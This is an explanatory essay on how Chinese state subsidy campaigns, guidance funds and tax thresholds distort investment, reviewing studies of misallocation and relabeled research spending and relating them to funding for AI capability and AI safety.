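# How state subsidy campaigns distort investment in frontier AI capability and AI safety

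## What is a subsidy campaign, and how does the money reach a firm?

In a subsidy campaign, a government names a priority industry and many levels of government support it at once with money, credit, land or tax breaks. China has run the best-documented campaigns, in semiconductors, solar panels and electric vehicles. Since 2017, when Beijing designated artificial intelligence (AI) a strategic technology, it has given AI many of the same kinds of support. Other governments also put public money into AI, through grants, tax credits and cheap compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models). The older Chinese campaigns have run long enough for economists and auditors to study how the money affected the firms that received it.

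A subsidy campaign is defined mainly by the involvement of many levels of government. Provinces and cities all act on the same signal with their own budgets, so they can repeat dozens of times a misjudgment that a single ministry handing out grants would make once. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) describes this as a "campaign" or "bee hive" style of policy, in which taking part is not really optional and every province and major city has set up an investment fund for the favoured industries, whether or not it has firms worth funding. This leads to duplication, with many local governments backing the same industry at the same time.

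With a cash grant, the government gives a firm money and takes no shares in return. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a study that the US Chamber of Commerce commissioned from the research firm Rhodium Group, lists the oil company Sinopec, the airline Air China and the electric car maker BYD among the biggest grant recipients of 2024 among listed companies, so grants also go to established industries. Tax cuts can cost more than grants. By the same study's figures, exempting buyers of electric and hybrid cars from purchase tax was worth about 192 billion yuan in 2025. China's central bank supplies cheap credit by lending to commercial banks at low rates on condition that they lend on to designated sectors. Its quota for this kind of science and technology lending rose from 200 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.2 trillion by early 2026. Local governments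 control land and can give a factory its site for little or nothing. The state can also buy shares, and much of the money for Chinese AI companies now arrives this way.

A firm rarely gets just one kind of support. Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, compare the system to a tournament in which the winners gain preferential access to several state-controlled resources at once. This makes it more valuable for a firm to look like a winner. They also note that Chinese firms often hire specialists to navigate the subsidy programmes.

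### Following one yuan

The state holds shares in firms through guidance funds, which are state investment funds that take stakes in firms, or in other funds, to steer capital into priority industries. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning ministry, introduced the term in 2005. Officials were meant to supply some of the money, and professional investors were meant to supply the rest, along with the investment judgment.

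A subsidy campaign in China starts when Beijing puts terms such as "strategic emerging industries" into five-year plans and the readouts of high-level meetings. Lower-level funds then use those terms to screen what they may buy. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which draws on interviews with Chinese investors and former state-firm employees, gives humanoid robots as an example. The industry ministry published guidelines for them in November 2023. Provinces and cities soon issued their own robot plans and set up dedicated funds, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market.

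The newest national vehicle, the national venture capital guidance fund, opened on 26 December 2025 under the NDRC and the Ministry of Finance. As Xinhua reported in *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), it has three tiers. A national fund company puts money into three regional funds (around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong), and these invest in sub-funds that buy shares in firms. Officials expect there to be more than 600 sub-funds. The central government wants technology that foreign governments cannot cut off, and it wants its money to attract other investors. According to Yicai's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*, it put in 100 billion yuan and hopes for a total of one trillion, or nine yuan from other investors for each of its own.

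A province or city then adds money, which need not come from its budget. Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, argue that these funds differ from state venture funds in Europe or South Korea partly in that they also turn the assets of state-owned companies into risk capital. The local government wants the firm, with its jobs and factory, in the city.

The yuan then reaches a fund manager. In venture capital the manager (the general partner) chooses the investments, while outside investors (the limited partners) supply most of the cash and in theory stay out of the decisions. In a guidance fund the government is a limited partner, but it often takes part in the decisions. In a survey that Wei and colleagues cite, government departments had the final say over investments in 29 per cent of guidance funds. Local governments also expected private investors to put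 in two to three times as much as the state did. Leading venture firms, which can raise money without state help, tended to stay away. Weaker firms signed up because they needed the state's money, but they were also worse at raising the private money that was supposed to follow.

This makes the hoped-for multiplication look doubtful. China's state auditors found in 2016 that private capital made up only 15 per cent of the money in a sample of 235 funds. Official documents use the term "social capital" for the money they hope to attract, but it also covers money from state-owned enterprises and state banks, according to a translator's note to the State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), the cabinet's rules for these funds. Much of the nine outside yuan may therefore also be state money. Boullenois and colleagues put the state's share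 of the money that limited partners supplied to Chinese private equity and venture funds at 81 per cent in 2025, up from 65 per cent in 2019. Using another provider's data on committed capital, Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports a share above 90 per cent for 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021.

The chain ends with a firm that wants cash to grow, such as Unitree Robotics, which was founded in Hangzhou in 2016 and remained relatively unknown for several years. After the 2023 guidelines, it quickly raised nearly one billion yuan from state and private investors, including Shenzhen Capital Group, which the Shenzhen government backs. Wang reports that Unitree has since filed to list its shares at a target valuation of 42 billion yuan.

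### Why patient capital turns impatient

Chinese officials call the money at the top of this chain "patient capital," meaning money that can stay invested through economic cycles and the failure of individual projects. The 2025 national fund has a life of 20 years, but Wang estimates that by the time the money reaches a company, it often comes with a demand for returns within three to five years.

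One factor is the official's career. Local leaders change post every three to five years, and their next post depends on what they can show by then. Announcing a large fund shows enthusiasm at once, while a chip that works in year nine helps a successor. Wei and colleagues' study gives an example from Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces. Its capital, Guiyang, set up a big data fund in 2016 with a state-backed insurance fund, which was to put in 20 to 30 billion yuan and attract 100 to 150 billion more. The provincial leader behind the big data strategy, Chen Min'er, moved to Chongqing in July 2017. By 2021 the researchers could not find a single investment by the fund. They also put this down to the province's lack of suitable start-ups, so the transfer was probably not the only cause. But they describe a general pattern in which successors do not want to answer for a predecessor's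 fund and start their own. Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign also makes spending a fund riskier than announcing one, since an official who loses state money may be accused of mismanaging state assets.

Another is the local reinvestment requirement (*fantou* in Chinese), under which a fund or company that takes a city's money must bring a set amount of investment back to that city. A manager with several city governments among the investors ends up looking for firms willing to open a plant in each city. Jin Yuhang, who runs a venture firm in Sichuan, complained in Caixin Global's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 1)* (2025) of having become "the Minister of Investment Promotion". Li and Ban defend geographic conditions as a way to spread innovation across the country while the central government keeps control, and they judge the funds "good enough" on the whole.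 But a firm that must have a building in a particular city by a set year will put money into the building first.

The strongest pressure probably comes from the redemption clause, which obliges a firm to buy its investors out, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for listing on a stock exchange. Suppose a fund pays 10 million yuan for shares in a chip start-up, and the contract requires the firm to return the money plus an illustrative 8 per cent simple interest a year if it has not listed within five years. If the firm lists, the fund keeps its shares. If it does not, the firm owes 14 million yuan when it is least able to pay. The investor therefore holds something close to a loan, with a chance to gain more if the shares rise in value, and the founder has a five-year deadline even if the technology needs longer.

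These clauses are now standard. The law firm Han Kun found them in nearly 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private equity deals in 2025, and Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a lawyers' guide, puts the share above 90 per cent, with founders personally liable in about two thirds of the arrangements. In *万亿创投基金到期大考，如何化解对赌困局？*, 曹 (2026), writing from inside an investment group that grew out of a research institute in Xi'an, recalls that the group's early deals had no such terms, and that firms without them later had trouble raising their next round. 曹 adds that most of those early companies, which consisted of a few people and some laboratory equipment, would have failed if they had signed such terms.

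When plenty of firms could list, few investors needed the buyback clauses. Then regulators tightened approvals, and only about 100 companies listed on mainland exchanges in 2024, down from 313 the year before. Investors began to demand buybacks. Courts sided with them in more than 82 per cent of buyback disputes, but fewer than 5 per cent of the disputes ended in full repayment, according to figures from the law firm Lifeng Partners in Caixin Global's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024). The clause therefore gives funds little protection, but it still frightens founders, who can be put on a national debtor blacklist. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court that investors must use the right within six months of the trigger has made the rush worse, since each fund wants to collect before the others do.

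Beijing knows about most of this. In January 2025 the State Council General Office barred governments from setting up funds to lure investment to their area, but only encouraged them to reduce or drop reinvestment ratios. The December 2025 national fund has no mandatory local reinvestment, though it also relies on money from local governments, whose officials' career incentives have not changed. In June 2026 the State Council issued the first national policy document to call for rules on redemption agreements. The same document tightened entry to the fund industry, and *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026) reports that no new private fund manager was able to register that month. Independent managers are losing ground to state-backed ones, which may lengthen investment horizons or may simply leave more decisions with officials on short postings.

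### How much money

Headline figures for Chinese state funds mix several quantities. A target is what a government says a fund should raise. Committed capital is what investors have formally promised, usually measured by the fund's registered capital. Paid-in capital is cash the fund has received, some of which may be unspent.

| Fund | Year | Billion yuan | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
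| Semiconductor fund, phase I | 2014 | 138.7 | Raised, against a target of 120 |
| Semiconductor fund, phase II | 2019 | 204 | Raised |
| Semiconductor fund, phase III | 2024 | 344 | Committed |
| National AI fund | 2025 | 60 | Announced size |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 | Central government money; the hoped-for total is 1,000 |
| All guidance funds together | End of 2024 | 7,700 | Committed |

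The semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, is the flagship. Its third phase, whose largest shareholder is the Ministry of Finance, is about as large as the first two combined (Lim 2024, *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*). Two ministries launched the AI fund in January 2025 to back early-stage companies in areas from compute and data to robots and self-driving cars. The rows of the table do not add up to a total, because part of the AI fund's money comes from the Big Fund's third phase, and the 7.7 trillion yuan covers guidance funds of every kind, including some that build infrastructure.

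Excluding infrastructure vehicles, Wang reports 6.44 trillion yuan in commitments against a target of 10.39 trillion, or about 62 per cent. These figures don't show how much cash has arrived, and the older evidence on that is not encouraging. By 2021 only 26 per cent of guidance funds had reached their target size, and only 633 of 1,849 had made any investment. That year Shenzhen, one of China's richest cities, closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back the 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. Li and Ban cite a larger total of 13 trillion yuan, but they describe it as target capital, so it is better read as a goal than as money raised. The State Council's 2025 rules seem to address the habit of counting promised money, since managers' fees on new funds should generally depend on the capital paid in or invested.

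The sums are still large. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms.

### The three drives

The chip drive grew out of a 15-year plan for "indigenous innovation" that the Chinese government published in 2006. It took its present form with the Big Fund in 2014 and the Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. The aim is to end dependence on foreign suppliers for chips and chipmaking machines. US export controls have made that aim more urgent, and the government renewed the fund in 2019 and 2024 as the controls tightened.

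The solar campaign began earlier and more locally. In the 2000s, cities and provinces tried to attract panel makers that sold mostly abroad. When foreign demand faltered after the 2008 financial crisis, the central government began paying for installations at home, first through the Golden Sun programme of 2009 and then, from 2011, through a guaranteed price for solar electricity. It cut that support sharply in May 2018. The campaign was meant to build an export industry and, later, to supply cleaner power.

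China began its electric vehicle campaign in 2009 with a pilot scheme that put subsidised vehicles into city fleets, and it extended subsidies to private buyers in 2010. The central government ended its purchase subsidy in 2022, though buyers still had a tax exemption in 2025. The government hoped to overtake foreign carmakers in a technology where their long experience with engines mattered less, and to reduce the country's use of imported oil.

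### What the money is for, and how it goes astray

AI subsidies, unlike those for solar panels, can serve two separate purposes, capability and safety. Capability spending makes systems able to do more by paying for chips, data centres, training runs and the researchers who design them. At the top end, it raises frontier capability, which is what the strongest models of the day can do. Safety spending is money, staff or compute that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. It goes to testing models for dangerous abilities before release, researching why they behave as they do, and monitoring what they do once people use them.

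The line between capability and safety spending is blurry. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful, and it also makes a better product. The same cluster of chips can run a safety experiment and then a commercial training run. A workable test is whether the firm would have bought the same thing anyway to sell more. If so, calling it safety spending adds nothing. Safety is difficult to subsidise because capability spending produces results an official can point to within one posting, such as a new data centre or a stock market listing, while successful safety work mostly prevents accidents, which is harder to show.

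Subsidies for either purpose can be distorted in several ways, including misallocation and relabeling. Misallocation means that capital and labour sit in firms where they produce less than they would elsewhere. It can happen without dishonesty, as when a city funds a mediocre chip company because it is local, or builds a data centre nobody rents. Relabeling means reporting existing or unrelated spending under the heading that earns the subsidy, as when a manufacturer books routine engineering as research. The spending is real and the firm may be a good one, but the government has paid for something that would have happened anyway.

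Subsidy fraud is a claim based on deliberate deception about what a firm made, sold or spent. The notorious example is a chip foundry in Wuhan that shut in 2021 without commercially producing any chips. Many claims break the rules only because of a mistake or a missing document. These claims are ineligible but not fraudulent, and an auditor must prove intent before calling one fraud.

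## Did the subsidies send capital to the wrong firms?

A subsidised factory can be profitable and still be a poor use of the money, because another firm might have produced more with the same capital. To measure this lost output, economists start from an economy without distortions, where every firm invests until one more unit of capital earns just enough to cover its cost. All firms pay the same cost, so the last unit earns the same everywhere. If it earns more in one firm than in another, moving a unit from the second to the first would raise total output. Economists can therefore use the gaps between firms to work out how much output is lost.

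If two identical firms share 100 units of capital equally, and each produces the square root of the capital it uses, each makes 7.07 units of output, for a total of 14.14. If the government then pays half of the first firm's capital costs, that firm expands to 80 units of capital, which leaves 20 for the other. The first now makes 8.94 and the second 4.47, for a total of 13.42, about 5 per cent less. Output falls, even with no fraud or idle machines, because the last unit of capital adds 0.056 in the subsidised firm and would add 0.112 in the other.

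A smaller subsidy does much less harm. If the government covers 18 per cent of the first firm's capital costs, the split moves only to about 60 and 40, and output falls by 0.5 per cent. Subsidising both firms at the same rate changes nothing, since total capital is fixed in this example. The loss comes from the difference between the two firms' subsidy rates, and it grows faster than that difference.

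In 2009 the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow turned this principle into a method for company accounts. Accounts show what a firm's capital earned on average, not what the last unit earned, but under standard assumptions the two move together (in the example the last unit always earns half the average). So economists calculate each firm's revenue per unit of capital and labour combined, called revenue productivity. Without distortions it would be equal across an industry even if some firms had better technology, because a better firm would expand until its falling price brought its revenue per unit of input into line with its rivals'. Firms with unusually high revenue productivity therefore have too little capital, and those with unusually low revenue productivity have too much. The wider the spread, the further the economy's total factor productivity (the output it obtains from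 a given amount of capital and labour) falls below its potential.

Bookkeeping errors also widen the spread of revenue productivity, as do fixed costs, because large firms can divide them over more sales. Changes in the spread after a policy begins are therefore better evidence of misallocation than its size in any one year. Chen, Herrera and Lugauer (2022), in *Policy and Misallocation*, compared narrowly defined Chinese industries that the government had targeted for support with those it had not. The spread widened in the targeted industries relative to the others, which suggests that the support lowered total factor productivity. Bookkeeping errors probably affect both groups alike, so they are unlikely to explain the result. The comparison would still mislead if officials had chosen industries where the spread was already widening.

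### The IMF's estimate for the whole economy

In *Industrial Policy in China*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) tried to estimate the loss for China as a whole. They used listed firms' financial reports and the official land registry to measure four kinds of support for favoured sectors: cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. To add these together, they converted each into a fiscal equivalent, the cash a government would have to give firms to provide the same benefit. A grant counts at face value, a tax break as the tax forgone, and cheap land as the discount on its price. Cheap credit counts as the interest saved, so a firm that borrows 100 million yuan at 3 per cent when others pay 5 per cent receives the equivalent of 2 million yuan a year.

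The total came to about 4 per cent of GDP a year, which would be more than 5 trillion yuan in an economy the size of China's in 2024. Both private and state-owned firms received it, and the proportion that came through the tax system grew over time. The four instruments do not include shares bought by guidance funds, so the figure leaves out the route by which much of the money now reaches AI companies.

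The researchers estimated how production would change without the policies, using a structural model. This is a set of equations describing how firms choose capital and labour, fitted to data on real firms. Across a broad sample of firms, they found that industrial policies pushed capital and labour in two directions. Subsidies tended to cause excess production, as in the two-firm example, because a firm that pays less than the true cost of its inputs keeps expanding even when the extra output is worth less than it costs to make. Trade and regulatory barriers tended to restrict production, because they keep competitors out and let the remaining firms charge more and make less.

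On balance, the misallocation reduced total factor productivity by about 1.2 per cent. Output is lower by that much for as long as the misallocation lasts, but growth does not fall by 1.2 points each year. Most of the 4 per cent is money that passes from the state to firms, whereas the 1.2 per cent is output that nobody gets. Dividing one figure by the other would not give the waste per yuan, because the productivity estimate also includes the effects of trade and regulatory barriers, which cost the budget little. The loss is modest for policies on this scale, but large enough that the IMF advised China to scale them back and disclose more about them.

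### Many cities, one industry

Much of the excess in a subsidy campaign comes from duplication. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used large language models to identify which of 3 million documents issued by Chinese governments between 2000 and 2022 set out an industrial policy, which industries each policy covered, and what tools it used. Because such models sometimes produce false answers, the researchers had them quote supporting passages, checked that those passages existed, and used further models to review the most important classifications. About 770,000 documents qualified. Central bodies issued 13 per cent of them, provinces 45 per cent and cities 38 per cent.

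Fang and colleagues listed the industries each city supported in each year and compared the lists of cities in the same province. The lists grew more alike over time. Cities whose lists resembled their neighbours' also did a larger share of their trade within their own borders, according to tax invoices from 2014 to 2018. The researchers take this as a sign of local protectionism, with each city shielding its own firms. But cities that make the same things would have less to sell each other anyway, so the invoices can't show how much of the pattern comes from deliberate barriers.

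They then ranked about 330 cities by how early each had begun to back an industry. By their estimates, support from the earliest cities was associated with about 15 per cent more newly registered capital in that industry, compared with about 2 per cent for the last cities. Latecomers attracted nearly as many new firms, but smaller ones. While the policy was in force, existing firms' revenue rose by about 1 per cent in the earliest cities and fell by about 10 per cent in the last. If the effect declines in a straight line, as their equation assumes, the revenue gain disappears after roughly the first 27 cities.

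Fang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is overcapacity, with too many firms already chasing the same customers by the time the later cities act. The other is that the later cities make worse choices. They were less likely to pick industries where they already had some strength, and they relied more on simple tools such as cash and cheap land than on research support or building a cluster of suppliers. Fang and colleagues call their results descriptive because they did not separate the effect of a policy from the reasons a city adopted it. A late city may also be joining an older industry with thinner profits, which would lower its firms' revenue whatever the city did.

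Cities back similar industries partly because they follow the same higher governments. A city was more likely to support an industry when its province or the central government did, and poorer cities followed more closely than rich ones. Mayors who moved also tended to favour the industries their previous city had backed. The influence of higher governments weakened for years, then strengthened again from 2013. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) found the same turning point in a separate collection of 3.7 million documents. They attribute it mainly to officials' incentives, which stopped rewarding local innovation and began to reward strict enforcement of central policy. In a 2026 summary, Luo and colleagues add that the change reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

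In *China's Industrial Policy*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019) studied shipyards worldwide and found that Chinese state support in the 2000s sharply raised investment, the number of yards and the country's share of the world market. The support also left the industry more fragmented, with more yards idle. State support similarly drew many new manufacturers into humanoid robots after 2023, though nobody yet knows how many will survive.

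### Did subsidised firms become more productive?

Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, followed listed Chinese firms from 2007 to 2018. They found that less productive firms tended to receive more subsidy, and that subsidised firms later had slower productivity growth. Subsidies that the government labelled as support for research and innovation did no better, and neither did those for new equipment. The one clear gain was slightly higher employment in the year of the subsidy, which fits what local officials want. A summary of the study on VoxChina, a website about research on China's economy, suggests that political and social aims may have outweighed efficiency in deciding who got direct subsidies.

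Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, matched subsidised firms with similar unsubsidised ones and found that subsidies raised innovation in higher-technology industries but lowered firms' economic performance in both higher- and lower-technology industries. A subsidy may therefore lead to new products or patents while making the recipient less efficient.

Results for other kinds of support are slightly more favorable. Fang and colleagues found that supportive policies were associated with higher firm productivity, but only briefly. Research support had the strongest positive link, while measures to attract new firms had a negative one, probably because they let in weaker firms. Industrial funds, which are similar to guidance funds, had no clear link. Cash subsidies had a positive link, but this is weak evidence that they made firms more productive, because Fang and colleagues measured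 productivity from revenue, which subsidies raise directly.

Other Asia-Pacific economies show a similar pattern. In *A New Wave of Industrial Policy in Asia-Pacific*, another IMF working paper, Arias, Georgieva and colleagues (2026) built a database of measures across the region from 2009 to 2024. About three quarters of the measures looked sensible in principle, for example because they backed sophisticated products close to what a country already made well. Yet in most of the economies studied, the support went to less productive industries, and the typical firm's productivity tended to fall afterwards. Support for more complex products did raise investment, but without a measurable gain in productivity or jobs. The paper warns that large shifts between sectors may take decades, longer than the 15 years its data cover.

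A subsidy can lower a firm's measured productivity even when it sends capital to the right place. On Hsieh and Klenow's reasoning, high revenue productivity is a sign that a firm is short of capital. If a subsidy gets capital to such a firm, the firm expands, its price falls, and its revenue per unit of input should drop towards the average. This makes the falls that Arias and colleagues report harder to interpret. It is a much weaker defence of the subsidies that Branstetter and colleagues studied, because the recipients had low productivity before they were subsidised, so they were probably neither short of capital nor especially efficient.

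### When a subsidy corrects a distortion

The two-firm example began with capital split evenly, but a real economy need not start there. Suppose the first firm has few competitors and charges well above its costs. It keeps its price up by producing less, so it uses less capital than it should, say 20 units, while the other firm uses 80. Without a subsidy, total output is 13.42. If the state pays half of the first firm's capital costs, the split becomes even and output rises to 14.14. The same subsidy lowered output in the earlier example, but here it raises output by offsetting the effect of the first firm's high price. Economists call this a second-best argument, meaning that when one distortion already exists, adding another can make things better.

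Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Preferential Credit Policy with Sectoral Markup Heterogeneity*, argue that China's cheap loans have worked this way. They cite an earlier estimate that Chinese industrial policy spending was at least 1.73 per cent of GDP in 2019, well below the IMF's 4 per cent, with cheap bank credit as the largest item. Using tax survey data on manufacturing firms in 887 narrow sectors from 2009 to 2020, they estimated each sector's markup, the ratio of price to the cost of making one more unit. They measured a firm's credit subsidy as the percentage by which its interest rate fell below the official benchmark, so a firm paying 3 per cent against a benchmark of 5 per cent has a subsidy of 40 per cent.

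High-markup sectors had higher revenue productivity, a sign that they were short of capital, and they also paid less for credit. Cheap loans might raise a sector's markups, so the researchers predicted each sector's markup from conditions in the counties where it had been concentrated in 2011. Sectors with higher predicted markups paid less for credit. Without using predicted markups, the link between markups and cheap credit was too weak to distinguish from chance.

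Chen and colleagues also found that sectors with larger credit subsidies had more zombie firms, meaning indebted firms that survive on cheap loans and have not earned enough to cover normal interest for two years running. By one of their estimates, raising the subsidy rate by one percentage point raised the share of zombie firms by about 4.3 points.

To weigh the gain against the harm, the researchers modelled the manufacturing economy with and without the preferential loans. Total factor productivity was 2.89 per cent below its efficient level with the loans and 5.52 per cent below without them. The loans therefore raised output and consumption by about 2.6 per cent. Zombies do little harm in this model because the firms that cheap credit keeps alive are small. The gain shrank only slightly when the researchers raised firms' fixed costs, and it remained substantial when they allowed new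 firms to enter. Li, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowing Constraints, Markups, and Misallocation*, found a similar mechanism among firms within an industry. Easier borrowing helps high-markup firms produce more, which brings their size closer to the efficient level.

The 2.6 per cent is probably too high. Markups differ between sectors considerably more in the model than in the Chinese data, which gives subsidies more to correct. The model also assumes that the government raises the money through a tax that distorts nothing, unlike any real tax. A larger simplification is that every firm in a sector gets the same subsidy rate. The researchers defend this by saying that rates in their data vary mainly between sectors. But it excludes the case that worries most critics, in which a bank lends cheaply to a large, badly run state firm and turns away a better private rival in the same industry.

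### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues compare sectors, while Branstetter and colleagues compare firms. Both findings could hold if officials sent cheap loans to industries that were short of capital but gave grants to the weaker firms within them. The widening spread that Chen, Herrera and Lugauer found within targeted industries is consistent with this. The estimates also cover different policies. The IMF's 1.2 per cent loss combines cash, tax breaks, credit, land and barriers to competition, while the 2.6 per cent gain reflects only credit to manufacturing. Cheap loans may have helped while grants and land subsidies did harm.

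At the level of whole industries, the findings do conflict. Fang and colleagues found that supportive policies tended to go to industries with lower productivity, and Arias and colleagues saw the same across most of the region, whereas Chen and colleagues found cheap credit going to sectors with higher productivity. One possible reason is that they measured government support differently. Policy documents show what a government announced, while a low interest rate may partly show that a bank considers a profitable sector a safe borrower. In that case, some of what Chen and colleagues count as a subsidy would have happened without any policy. They also accept in their summary, *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?* (2026), that the same loans would make misallocation worse if they went to low-return or declining sectors, so their result supports this particular pattern of lending but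 not subsidies in general.

None of the studies measures long-run learning, in which a firm loses money at first but later produces cheaply because it has made so many units. They also leave out knowledge that spreads to other firms and the value to a government of not depending on foreign suppliers. Hsieh and Klenow's method compares firms in a given year, and the productivity studies follow them for a decade or so at most. These limits matter especially for AI, because a company that buys chips and trains models for years before it sells much has very little revenue relative to its capital. Its accounts look the same as those of a badly run firm that survives only on public money.

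## How much of the research that firms reported was real?

Branstetter and colleagues found, in a study of listed companies, that Chinese subsidies labelled as support for research did no more for firms' productivity than other subsidies. One possible reason is that firms relabelled some ordinary costs as research. The best measurements of this relabelling come from China's tax cut for high-technology firms. A firm qualifies only if its reported research spending exceeds a fixed share of its sales, so economists can look for distorted figures around that threshold.

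### A tax cut with a threshold

Chinese companies normally pay 25 per cent tax on their profits, but those certified as high-technology enterprises pay 15 per cent. The science ministry, the finance ministry and the tax administration set the current conditions in the *Measures for the Administration of High-tech Enterprise Accreditation* (2016). Over the previous three accounting years, a firm must have spent at least 5 per cent of its sales on research if it sells up to 50 million yuan a year, 4 per cent if it sells between 50 and 200 million, and 3 per cent if it sells more. The certificate lasts three years. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Notice on high-tech enterprise accreditation and management in 2026* (2026) applies the same conditions to this year's applicants.

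Economists call such a threshold a notch, because a small increase in reported spending brings a large jump in benefit. Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan and taxable profit of 40 million, and spends 6 million on research. To reach 3 per cent, it has to report 9 million, which is 3 million more than it spends. The lower rate would cut its tax from 10 million to 6 million.

If the firm spends 3 million more on real research, its taxable profit falls to 37 million and its tax to 5.55 million. That leaves it with 31.45 million after tax, up from 30 million, plus whatever the research brings in later. If it instead relabels 3 million of existing office costs as research, it spends nothing extra, pays 6 million in tax and keeps 34 million. Relabeling leaves it 2.55 million better off than real research would, and the only drawback is the risk of being caught.

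The advantage of relabeling over real research grows as a firm gets further below the threshold. Each extra million yuan of real research costs 850,000 yuan after tax at the lower rate, so a firm more than about 4.7 million yuan short loses money by doing the research, unless the research pays for itself. Relabeling still saves that firm 4 million yuan. The option to relabel therefore draws in firms that do little research and would otherwise have stayed out.

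Local governments add cash to the tax cut. *2020年线上高新技术企业培育认定培训教材* (Wei, 2020), a training course for applicants in Yunnan province, lists a payment of 100,000 or 300,000 yuan for a first certification, depending on the firm's size. Jiangsu, a richer province, pays at least 300,000 yuan to firms on its list of candidates, according to the briefing *高新技术企业认定政策解读* (2020). These payments hardly matter to the firm in the example, but a small Yunnan firm with 1 million yuan of taxable profit saves only 100,000 yuan a year from the lower rate, so the payment at least doubles its first-year gain.

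### Finding relabeled research in tax records

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. A tax reform had just replaced a single threshold of 5 per cent with thresholds of 6, 4 and 3 per cent, and had cut the ordinary tax rate from 33 to 25 per cent.

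Large clusters of firms reported research just at the threshold for their size, which was 6 per cent for small firms, 4 for medium-sized firms and 3 for large ones. No group clustered at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms, which had their own low tax rates until 2008, did not cluster before the reform but began to cluster at 3 per cent once it removed those rates. The tax cut clearly changed what firms reported, but the clusters alone cannot show whether the firms also did more research.

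To find that out, the researchers used a feature of Chinese accounting. Companies record research as one part of their administrative expenses, next to managers' pay, travel and office equipment. Inventing a purchase is risky, because the tax administration keeps invoice records that include the other party to the transaction. Moving a real expense from one administrative heading to another is much easier to do and much harder for an auditor to spot. (A subsidy for AI safety work would meet a similar problem, since the same engineers may do both safety and ordinary product work.)

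If firms were relabeling other administrative expenses as research, those expenses should drop suddenly at the threshold, and they did. The drop equalled 0.8 per cent of sales among large firms, about a quarter of the research they needed to report, and 1.3 to 1.4 per cent among smaller firms. The researchers found no such drop away from the thresholds, and no sign that firms understated their sales to raise their ratio of research to sales.

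A firm's office costs might drop for innocent reasons, such as starting to record research that it had carelessly booked as overhead, or cutting overhead to pay for research. Chen, Liu and colleagues re-estimated their results assuming that a quarter of the drop was innocent, and little changed. They did not report what would happen if the innocent share were much larger, so this remains the weakest part of the argument.

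They then built a model in which each firm chooses how much real research to do and how much other spending to relabel as research, with the risk of punishment rising steeply as the relabeled share grows. They fitted it to large firms, which account for more than 80 per cent of research spending. They estimated that relabeling made up 24.2 per cent of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3 per cent for a firm near the bottom of the range to 42.3 per cent for one near the top. Firms with few promising research projects relabeled the most.

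So about three quarters of the reported research was real, even among firms with a strong reason to exaggerate. The typical firm that responded to the tax cut did 16.4 per cent more real research than it otherwise would have. Chen, Liu and colleagues estimate that doubling real research would raise a firm's total factor productivity by 9 per cent, within the range that studies of richer countries have found.

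The 24.2 per cent figure applies only to large manufacturers that responded to this tax cut between 2008 and 2011, not to all Chinese research. Firms far from a threshold had less to gain by relabeling, but they still had something to gain because China also let companies deduct 150 per cent of their research spending from taxable profit, with no threshold. The model does not include this deduction.

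Whether the scheme was worth its cost depends on how far knowledge spreads between firms. If it does not spread at all, the model shows a loss to society of 0.14 per cent, nearly all of it from the cost of certification and relabeling. The scheme breaks even if a doubling of research by all research firms would raise each firm's productivity by a further 6.9 per cent through what it learns from the others. Estimates from other studies are nearer 20 per cent, which would give a gain of 0.27 per cent even after the cost of relabeling.

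### Could most research firms have been faking?

*From Imitation to Innovation* (König, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives a much bleaker estimate. It studies how Chinese manufacturers improved their productivity between 2007 and 2012. In its model, a firm can either copy better firms or try to discover something new, and the model treats firms that report research as trying to discover something. In one version, some firms can collect research subsidies merely by claiming to do research. To match the data, about 10 per cent of all firms would need this ability, and two thirds of the firms that reported research would be faking it.

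The two estimates, two thirds of firms and a quarter of spending, are compatible if the firms that fake research are small, and in this version many of them are unproductive firms that would spend little on research anyway. The models also differ in that Chen, Liu and colleagues assume that firms exaggerate real research, while König and colleagues allow firms to claim research they do not do.

The two-thirds figure is still weak evidence. König and colleagues also fitted a version of their model in which no firms fake research and the government makes research cheaper for some firms than for others. They could not tell from the data which version was right. The version without faking implies that Chinese research is less productive. The version with faking implies that honest research is about twice as likely to succeed, because it counts some of the failures as fake research.

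The same ambiguity affects comparisons with other economies. König and colleagues found research more productive in Taiwan than in mainland China. Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that relabeling explains the low measured returns on the mainland, because fake research drags down the average. Faking could produce the gap, but so could worse research or research by the wrong firms.

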